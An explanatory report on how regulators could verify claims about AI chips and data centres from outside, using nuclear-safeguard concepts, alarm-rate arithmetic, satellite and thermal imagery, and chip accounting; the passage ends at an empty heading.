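# Verifying the state of AI systems and compute facilities from indirect evidence

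## What has to be checked, and why often only indirectly

Verification means checking someone else's claim. In AI governance, the claims are mostly about computing: how many chips a company or state owns, where it keeps them, and what it runs on them. Most of the research dates from 2023 or later and starts from the concern that a rule for advanced AI, such as a limit on the computing used for one model, is worth little to a party that cannot tell whether the others follow it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count anything that raises one party's confidence in another's compliance as a verification mechanism, which usually means a way of detecting violations.

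Suppose an operator tells a regulator that a data centre holds 50,000 AI chips and that they run only inference. The regulator is not allowed to enter the building and has to decide how much to trust these claims.

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. AI chips are processors that specialise in the large volume of arithmetic modern AI requires, and they are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training runs large amounts of data through the model and corrects the weights step by step, which for the largest models occupies thousands of chips for months. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers, without changing the weights. Customers send their questions to an endpoint, a network address at which a provider offers a named model. The same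 chips can often do both training and inference, so a correct count of them does not show whether they run only inference.

The operator's one sentence raises five questions:

1. Does the site exist as described, and is it the only one?
2. How much computing does it hold?
3. Where are the chips? (An operator can buy 50,000 and install 40,000.)
4. What are the chips doing: inference, training, or work that has nothing to do with AI?
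5. Which model do customers get when they query the endpoint?

Outside evidence tends to bear on only one or two of these questions. A satellite image can confirm that a large building with heavy cooling stands where the operator said it would, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that finding a data centre falls far short of knowing its use. Test queries to a public endpoint bear on the fifth question, but would not reveal a model that the operator runs only for itself.

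The gaps matter because an operator who wants to cheat can choose where to do it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a set of checks is about as effective as its weakest check. If a regulator would detect a hidden training run at the declared site 90% of the time, but a second, undeclared site only 30% of the time, it should assume a 30% chance of catching a cheater. The rule is rough, because an operator might spread small violations across several checks or find the least visible route too expensive, but it suggests improving the weakest check first.

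### Why the verifier stays outside

Going in would help a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, has a formula for how many items an inspector must examine to find a discrepancy, and it carries over to chips without much trouble. As the IAEA (2022) gives it in its *Safeguards Glossary*, the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D the number that must be defective for the violation to matter, and β the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will tolerate. Suppose the 50,000 chips sit in 6,250 servers of eight, and the operator has emptied 125 servers to send 1,000 chips elsewhere. For a nine-in-ten chance of opening at least one empty server, the inspector has to open 115, fewer than 2 percent of the total. (This assumes that the inspector picks at random and recognises an empty server on sight.)

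Counting chips is easy for anyone who can reach them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. Visits become expensive when a regulator has hundreds of sites to cover, some of them abroad. A visitor looking at a rack of running servers also cannot see what they compute. The most demanding kind of audit would involve short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception. The same paper cites a judgement that such an audit is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

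Secrecy is the harder obstacle. An operator cannot simply hand over a model's weights to prove which model it serves, because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The same machines also hold training code and customers' data. According to Baker and colleagues, a competitor could exploit little in a statement of which chips an operator owns and where they are. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a full account of what the chips run would contain an AI company's most valuable assets, so much of their work is on ways to test a model inside sealed computers that release only a verdict.

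Between states, the objection to inspections is as much about security as about trade secrets, because inspectors from one side could spy on the other. Weapons inspections have faced the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* starts from Russia's suspension of its participation in the New START treaty and its opposition to intrusive visits, and examines how far remote sensing could replace such visits.

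Indirect evidence is not always technically necessary. Scher and Thiergart argue that, with enough political will, access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A domestic regulator might obtain a legal right of entry, but a rival state would have to negotiate for one. Until it succeeds, it must rely on what it can measure at a distance and what the operator chooses to tell it.

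### Correct and complete

Even if the regulator proved that the site holds 50,000 chips and that all of them run inference, the operator could still own a second site that trains models. If the operator's declaration omitted that site, it would be correct, since every statement in it is true, but incomplete.

The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the IAEA checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors began by checking correctness, which meant verifying a state's report of what material it had. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. Its board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should also verify completeness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). For states under comprehensive agreements, the IAEA now aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities,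 and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework, and theirs has much the same structure. The verifier checks that declared computing happened as declared and obeyed the rules. It then checks that declared sites do no undeclared work and that there are no undeclared sites. The regulator in the example therefore has to check completeness both inside the declared site and beyond it. The claim that the site runs only inference covers every hour of every chip in the building, and the claim that there is no other site covers everywhere else.

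Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. A verifier checking correctness can start from a declared site and compare the declared figure with its own, but to check completeness it has to search for what was not declared. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing there, or the search may have been poor. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, nobody can deal with this problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned, yet a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate. The IAEA promises "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

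### Who controls the sensor, and what else could explain the reading

In arms control, national technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic sensors and interception equipment, which it can use to monitor another state without its permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia rely on them for most of what they need to know about compliance, and have supplemented them with data exchanges and on-site inspections since the 1980s. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarises it, each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment.

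Such instruments are attractive because the inspected party does not own them. By contrast, a data centre's operator controls much of the evidence about it. The operator keeps the logs, administers the chips that report their own activity, and employs the staff whom a regulator might interview. It therefore matters who controls the sensor behind any signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter on the site's supply cable because the verifier can secure it against tampering. The verifier also needs authentication, which the IAEA requires, meaning assurance that a reading came from the instrument in question and that nobody altered it on the way. Even with a perfect meter, the operator still decides how the site uses the power.

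A reading that suggests a violation may also have an innocent explanation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as far more dual-use than fissile material, or even than tools for DNA synthesis, and this is probably the deepest difference between checking data centres and checking nuclear plants. Weapons-grade uranium in the wrong place is suspicious in itself, while a busy data centre is normal. A power meter, for example, picks up the regular rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, but any other load with a similar rhythm would produce the same reading. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, even the compliant data centre, which serves customers, runs a few small training jobs in the background, and the test has to distinguish that mixture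 from a site where one large training run has replaced the serving.

### How often an alarm is right

Two rates describe how well a test distinguishes violations from compliance. The detection rate is the share of violations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags. When a test raises an alarm, a regulator most wants to know the chance that the site is in violation. That chance depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common violations are.

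Suppose 5 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and a test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites. On average, it flags 4.5 violators and about 50 compliant sites. The regulator therefore has about 54 flagged sites, of which roughly one in twelve is in violation. Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. Before the test, the odds that any given site is in violation are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two rates, 90/5 = 18, making them 18 to 199, or about 1 to 11.

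A better detection rate would hardly help. If the test caught every violator, the share of true alarms would rise only to one in eleven. The false-alarm rate and the number of sites matter far more:

| Sites checked (5 in violation) | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | about 50 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 | 4 in 5 |
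| 10,000 | 5% | about 500 | 1 in 112 |

The detection rate is 90 percent in every row. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the situation in the last row to arise as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more ordinary buildings to rule out.

In its statistical tests of nuclear accounts, the IAEA generally sets the false-alarm rate low, at around 1 percent, to limit the number of false anomalies to investigate. It is less strict about detection, and its usual sampling levels aim for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of selecting a falsified item, depending on the case. That makes sense if the aim is partly deterrence, since even a 20 percent chance of exposure might deter a state.

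A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a window of time or a whole run. The test by Kimpson and colleagues examines power readings in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window. A day has 288 such windows, so a regulator who raised an alarm for every flagged window could expect about three false alarms a day from every innocent site. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues use a much stricter rate of 0.1 percent per run.

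The test is still useful. A site that fails has a one-in-twelve chance of being in violation, sixteen times the chance before the test, and a site that passes has a chance of only about 1 in 1,900. A failed test justifies a question to the operator and perhaps a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from requests for clarification through focused investigation to temporary pauses and partial penalties. Layered schemes, which combine several kinds of evidence, are a way to move through these steps with fewer mistakes.

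### Four ways to be wrong

The two rates correspond to two kinds of failure. A miss occurs when the test does not flag a violation, and a false alarm occurs when it flags a site that has no violation. Both can result from random noise, in which case taking more measurements reduces them.

Deception is different because the operator has arranged the reading. The IAEA's list of nuclear concealment methods includes tampering with cameras and seals, falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel for real fuel, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, and obstructing inspectors. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in a data centre. For example, an operator could borrow chips for an inspection and return them afterwards. Repeating a measurement helps little if the operator repeats the deception, and a detection rate measured without an adversary can badly overstate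 the rate against one. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The most effective disguise they tried concealed up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, although using a full day of readings restored most of the lost detection.

Finally, accurate evidence can go out of date. An operator could move chips a month after an inspector counts them. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to check by estimating how long a violation would take. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, while starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months, so plutonium metal needs far more frequent checks. For AI, the right frequency depends on what is being checked. A large training run takes months, so monthly evidence might well catch it. An operator can switch from inference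 to training much faster if the links between the chips are fast enough for both, and a provider can change the model behind an endpoint without any physical change to the facility.

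## Satellite, aerial and thermal images of data centres

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide from above. It covers many hectares and uses as much electricity as a town. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the data centre usually releases through cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the operator's permission. A regulator checking a claim of 50,000 chips might therefore start with images, which can show whether a data centre is at the declared address and roughly how much computing hardware it could hold.

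Much of the public work on images of data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of large sites and gave cooling as a key reason outsiders can find them, since chips worth billions of dollars would overheat without massive chillers.

### What each resolution shows

The European satellite mission Sentinel-2 provides free images with a resolution of 10 metres, meaning each pixel covers a 10-metre square of ground. A large cooling fan, 5.5 metres across, fills about a quarter of a pixel, so fans are too small to count in these images. The images do show cleared land, new roads and roofs, and they are taken often enough for an analyst to work out roughly when clearing began and when the roof went on. Epoch AI has used them to measure whole campuses by tracing the edge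 of the cleared ground.

Commercial satellites take much sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives 50 centimetres as the coarsest resolution at which an analyst can identify the equipment around a data centre. At 50 centimetres, the same large fan is 11 pixels wide. Many cooling units have much smaller fans, and counting those requires 30 centimetres or finer, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

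| Resolution | Usual source | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | Cleared land, roads, roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Generators, substations, large cooling towers |
| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial images | Small fans on individual cooling units |
| A few centimetres | Aircraft and drones | Equipment in detail, also from the side |

Aircraft give the best view, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that flights need access to the airspace, which a state with a large hidden facility is likely to refuse.

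How analysts combine these sources depends on price. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation. Even at the lowest price, one pass over 10,000 square kilometres would cost about $150,000, and a search for new construction needs repeated passes. A sensible approach is to look for newly cleared land on the free images and buy sharp images of only the few sites that seem worth the price.

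A verifier that buys satellite images also depends on the seller. The Space Review reports that during the conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. Unlike a data centre's operator, a government might control the satellites, so a verifier without its own could lose access to images when it most needs them.

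### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

Both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI relies on three features which in combination separate a modern AI data centre from warehouses and factories:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. In some images the fans appear only as dark holes.
- **Backup generators**, mostly diesel, keep the site running if its main supply fails. They look like rows of long boxes beside the building. They have no visible fans, which distinguishes them from cooling units, and sometimes have exhaust stacks.
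- **A substation** brings the voltage of the grid down to a level that the site can use. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China it often sits inside a building, and the Federation found the same in the United Arab Emirates.

If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays around the edge of a large building, the Federation's advice is to assume a warehouse.

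No single feature identifies a data centre. Hospitals and hotels have chillers too, and a substation beside a data centre may serve the factory next door. The combination of features is distinctive mainly because of its scale, so smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs a bank of cooling towers or large chillers. This cooling equipment stands out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of commercial buildings.

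Koopmanschap and Barten cite one supporting test, of a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify buildings from satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

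Finding a site is also harder than recognising one. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI has discovered some, but it had hints about where to look. After press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

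Someone searching for an undeclared data centre may not know even roughly where to look, and the operator may have chosen a building whose power lines have another plausible explanation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of aluminium smelters, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre, and considers inspecting all of them in case one has been converted. Baker and colleagues also think images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an operator actively conceals a facility, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

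### From fans to megawatts

Once an analyst knows that a building is a data centre, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat, so an operator has to install enough cooling for all the chips it plans to run, and it has little reason to buy much more.

Epoch AI's estimate begins with the type of cooling. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils and has many small ones; at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, each chiller has 24. The analysts then count the units and measure whatever they can see from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the area of the unit. To turn these measurements into a capacity, they use a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling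 products. The last step is a division:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, which do no computing. To estimate the whole site's electricity demand, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by another factor that covers cooling and other losses at peak load. This factor is 1.2 by default for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

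A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. The image shows 7 cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI could compare this with a permit document, which states the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling tower capacity, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies

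144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW,

which differs from the model by less than 1 percent.

The towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat, which is more than the chips use. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between the building's IT power and the whole site's demand. Epoch AI's default assumption for Google is that total demand is 1.2 times IT power, so the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 MW. These figures are all capacities, so a half-empty building with all its cooling installed would give the same result.

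### From megawatts to chips

A regulator usually cares about chips, and here the estimate needs information that no image contains. Epoch AI uses

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead),

where the overhead covers the processors, memory and network equipment that the AI chips need around them. For servers without better data Epoch AI takes a combined factor of 1.74, from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system. Suppose that a site has 100 MW of IT power and that each chip draws 1 kW. Each chip then accounts for 1.74 kW, and the site could run about 57,500 chips.

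The power per chip depends on the model of chip, which Epoch AI sometimes learns from the company. Otherwise it infers the model from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The estimated number of chips is sensitive to this guess. If the chips in the 100 MW site drew 0.7 kW each, there would be room for about 82,000.

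To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts the total into H100-equivalents by dividing the site's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The result also depends on the chip model, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. Its figures for a Meta site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, come to about 1,135 per megawatt.

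### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. When it compared the model's predictions with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. A further analysis suggested that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

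This record probably somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI says in a note that the largest error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. The model will therefore fit those sites better than new ones, and the range of 77 to 118 percent does not come from a test on unseen sites. Some of the reference figures are also estimates. There is little sign that any of the companies was trying to mislead people who count fans, but an operator under a treaty might install surplus cooling at one site or disguise it at another.

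Even if the factor of 1.4 is accurate, it leaves a wide margin. For the 100 MW site it means between about 71 and 140 MW, or about 41,000 to 80,000 chips, and one estimate in five would be off by more than that. The regulator's 50,000 chips, at 1 kW each, would need 87 MW. An estimate of 87 MW would fit the declaration, but it would also fit 40,000 chips, so an operator who had installed the other 10,000 elsewhere would pass. The method is much better at catching large false declarations. If the operator declared 50,000 chips and the cooling implied 200,000, the gap would be far too big to be explained by the model's error.

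### Two sites, and what the companies had said

The Federation of American Scientists tested imagery on two real sites. The first was a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 with 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 15 October the company said that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road, so the company had broken ground as it said.

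A Khazna press release of 21 April 2025 called the steel structures complete, which was apparently wrong. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, but it does not quite refute the claim on its own. Later images are stronger evidence against it. In May and June the builders were still covering the foundation with what are probably concrete slabs, and on 22 August part of the foundation was still exposed. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

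The images were also a good guide to the schedule. Khazna first promised to start operating within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months. The site never looked on course to meet that date. In the same month as the claim about steel, the company moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026, which the Federation finds much more realistic. The Federation suspects that the early dates were marketing, but images cannot show whether the company exaggerated or was honestly delayed.

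The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds about 200,000 AI chips and got part of its electricity from gas turbines on the site. The permit process had covered 15 turbines, but an environmental group commissioned a flight to photograph them in spring 2025, and the images showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

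The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation, but it quotes neither xAI nor the local health authority. Either of them might have raised the questions of how many turbines were running and whether the rules required a permit for temporary ones, which the photographs cannot answer. The later approval suggests that the authority did not object to 15 turbines as such, but it does not show what the authority thought of the other 20.

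The turbine count is hard to dispute, and the case is about as favourable as image evidence gets, because turbines are large, separate objects that stand outdoors and a written document gave a number to compare the count with. Estimates of power at the same site were less precise. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's figures for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation did better by comparing substations. The local utility had stated that one substation would supply 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size, so the Federation assumed about 150 MW for it as well. This matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW.

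### Whether the site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months, and little changes on the outside after construction ends. Ordinary images are therefore much weaker evidence of whether a data centre is in use than of whether it has been built. This matters for any rule about what an operator does with its chips.

Satellite images can show whether a data centre's cooling fans are turning. Many satellites record the different colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so moving objects such as fan blades get coloured fringes. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a set of annotated images, the analysts judged two buildings to be operational because many of the cooling fans had fringes and cars were parked at the entrances. They put the site's IT power at 133 MW. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans on the first building had fringes, construction equipment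 was still around, and the ground near the second building was unfinished. The analysts judged that construction was in its last phase and recorded 0 MW of IT power.

Both verdicts seem reasonable, but they rest on judgement. A turning fan shows that the cooling is on, but engineers also run the cooling to test it before the chips do any work. An operator who knew about the fringes could also leave the fans running. Parked cars are weaker evidence, and the Federation treats them only as a sign that staff are probably on site.

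Analysts therefore tend to combine images with other evidence, some of which comes from the operator. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note on Colossus 2, a newer xAI site. The note concludes that 110,000 Nvidia chips are in operation, because the turbines look connected, there is little construction around them, and Musk had posted about the site earlier. The images support the conclusion that something is running, but the figure of 110,000 can hardly have come from them.

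Thermal images look more promising because they record heat directly. SatVu, a company in London, sells them to investors who want to know when a data centre starts operating. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), it claims that images with a resolution of 3.5 metres reveal this, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and show which substations and cooling units are under load. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is doubtful because thick cloud blocks the infrared light that thermal cameras record.

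SatVu offers a single image as evidence. In a separate announcement, it says the image clearly shows which parts of a major American data centre are active and which are dormant. The site is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, and SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it published the image. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* adds that SatVu did not name the facility, which makes it harder to compare the image with records of what was running that day. The site also illustrates a limit of the method, because a hall full of mining computers gives off the same kind of heat as a hall full of AI chips.

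SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. The Federation expects useful detail from it but lists thermal images of data centres as a subject for future research. Independent results are scarce. Journalists whose work appears at the Pulitzer Center examined 25 years of satellite images and found a heat island around a data centre in Pando, Uruguay. However, they already knew where the data centre was, and a large building surrounded by paved ground tends to warm the area even if nothing inside is switched on. In a proper test, analysts would try to tell busy sites from idle ones in thermal images, without being told which is which, and researchers would compare their answers with electricity records.

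Thermal imaging also has physical limits. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two channels near 11 and 12 micrometres, whose difference corrects for water vapour in the air, and the satellites that have these channels produce much less detailed images. This matters less on land, where an analyst may only need to know that one roof is warmer than the next, but it is a serious problem for monitoring underwater data centres. Operators can also make the heat at the surface fainter by sinking the equipment deeper and spreading it out more widely.

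### The case against relying on images

In late 2024 the AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation's summary of their view, an image shows little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

The Federation concedes that satellite images cannot show chips or what they are doing, but argues that the images are still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for broadly estimating capacity. It also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show the layout of the foundations, from which an analyst could estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

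The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's work has weakened the objection about power, at least for capacity, since it can often estimate a large site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4. The objection about chip types still stands. When the operator does not disclose the type, Epoch AI infers it from purchase records, and a mistake there also makes the chip count wrong. What the chips are used for remains almost entirely unknown. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and it says in its methodology that it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use. An image can roughly test the regulator's figure of 50,000 chips, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they run only inference, because the same cooling serves training and inference.

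### When the cooling misleads

The estimate depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the units for evaporative cooling towers, and its model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove heat without evaporating water. The mistake changed the capacity assigned to every unit, so counting the units more carefully would not have corrected the estimate. Comparing the estimate with the building's size would not have revealed the mistake if the figure had been plausible.

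Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans on the outside, although one of them can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI can recognise these buildings, as it did in Mississippi, because it knows what Amazon's buildings look like, but its cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. Until then, a verifier would have to estimate their capacity from other evidence, such as permits for their backup generators.

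## Counting AI chips and checking where they are

In chip accounting, a verifier estimates how many chips exist, subtracts those it can place at known sites, and tries to work out where the rest are. Unlike satellite analysis, which starts from a building and works towards the chips inside it, this method could lead the regulator with the declaration of 50,000 chips to suspect a second site before finding the building.

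Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor, while covert buildings may be hard to detect. They also expect operators to get better at training one model across many separate sites, so a search would have to cover small buildings too.

### What the remainder contains

The basic sum is

remainder = chips sold − chips retired − chips located.

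For the whole world, "sold" means every AI chip that manufacturers have delivered, while for one country or company it means the chips it has acquired minus those it has passed on. Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar difference, called "material unaccounted for", and compare it with their measurement error.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small real-world example of counting AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites press figures that Megaspeed has imported at least 136,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the import figure.

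Those 50,000 chips might be in China, where American law forbids their sale. They might also be idle in a warehouse or on their way to a site, or somebody may have miscounted. We can't tell from the subtraction which explanation is right. Epoch AI treats the case as an allegation, and its estimate of the number of chips Megaspeed diverted has a lower bound of zero. American prosecutors are investigating the company, which says it complies with export controls, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

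The remainder is also much less certain than the figures it comes from. Suppose a country has bought 1 million H100-equivalents, with a typical error of 5 percent, and a verifier has located 900,000 of them, with a typical error of 10 percent. The remainder is 100,000. If the two errors are independent, its typical error is

√(50,000² + 90,000²) ≈ 103,000,

so the result fits a country with nothing missing about as well as one with 200,000 chips missing. Finding more sites does not solve this. Even if the verifier located every chip, the errors in the two large totals would still hide a stock of that size.

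The sales figure can be too high or too low. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent. This error alone created a remainder about as large as Colossus 2, the xAI site that Epoch AI lists as the largest by computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

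Unrecorded production, by contrast, makes the remainder too small. This matters most for China, whose output outsiders have to estimate. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast that Huawei will produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Sales records can also name the wrong buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

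Chips in transit can leave a large gap in a count of AI chips because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last three months. If chips also take about three months to go into service, as Epoch AI assumes, then a fifth of the world's total would be missing from working data centres even if nobody hid anything.

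The figure for located chips depends on many site estimates, most of which are uncertain, though some of their errors cancel out. If Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 four times out of five and their errors are independent, the total for its 96 sites would usually be right to within 10 percent. But the estimates share assumptions, such as how much power a server needs beyond its AI chips. An error in that assumption shifts the count in the same direction at every site where the analysts used it.

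The estimates of how many chips a company owns and how many are at its known data centres also have to come from separate evidence. Epoch AI bases its estimate of how many chips xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centres. Subtracting the chips at those data centres from that estimate would leave a remainder near zero, however many chips xAI had hidden. Epoch AI says it avoids this circularity by using only the independent parts of its ownership data.

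### How much of the world's computing has a known address

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered "an estimated 15% of AI compute that has been delivered by chip manufacturers globally", as quoted by 404 Media. The 15 percent was the share that Epoch AI had found and analysed, though some press reports mistakenly described it as the hidden share.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, so probably between 21 and 70 percent is outside the database. Most of that is unlikely to be deliberately hidden. Epoch AI prioritises large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States. Coverage tripled in a year largely because its analysts kept adding sites, and an ordinary data centre they have not yet added counts as uncovered.

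For the same reason, nobody can use the database to rule out a large hidden site. The bookkeeping error of April 2026 implies a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, and the total has grown since. Even at the top of the interval, the 21 percent not located would be about 4 million, enough for almost four sites the size of Colossus 2. To rule out even one such site by subtraction, a verifier would have to locate about 95 percent of the world's computing and know that percentage to within a few points. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about half a percent of the total, far too small to detect this way.

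A verifier concerned with one country needs a separate count of the chips there, because chips left unaccounted for in a global count could be anywhere. However, the records needed for a national count are often much worse outside the United States.

### Records that narrow the remainder

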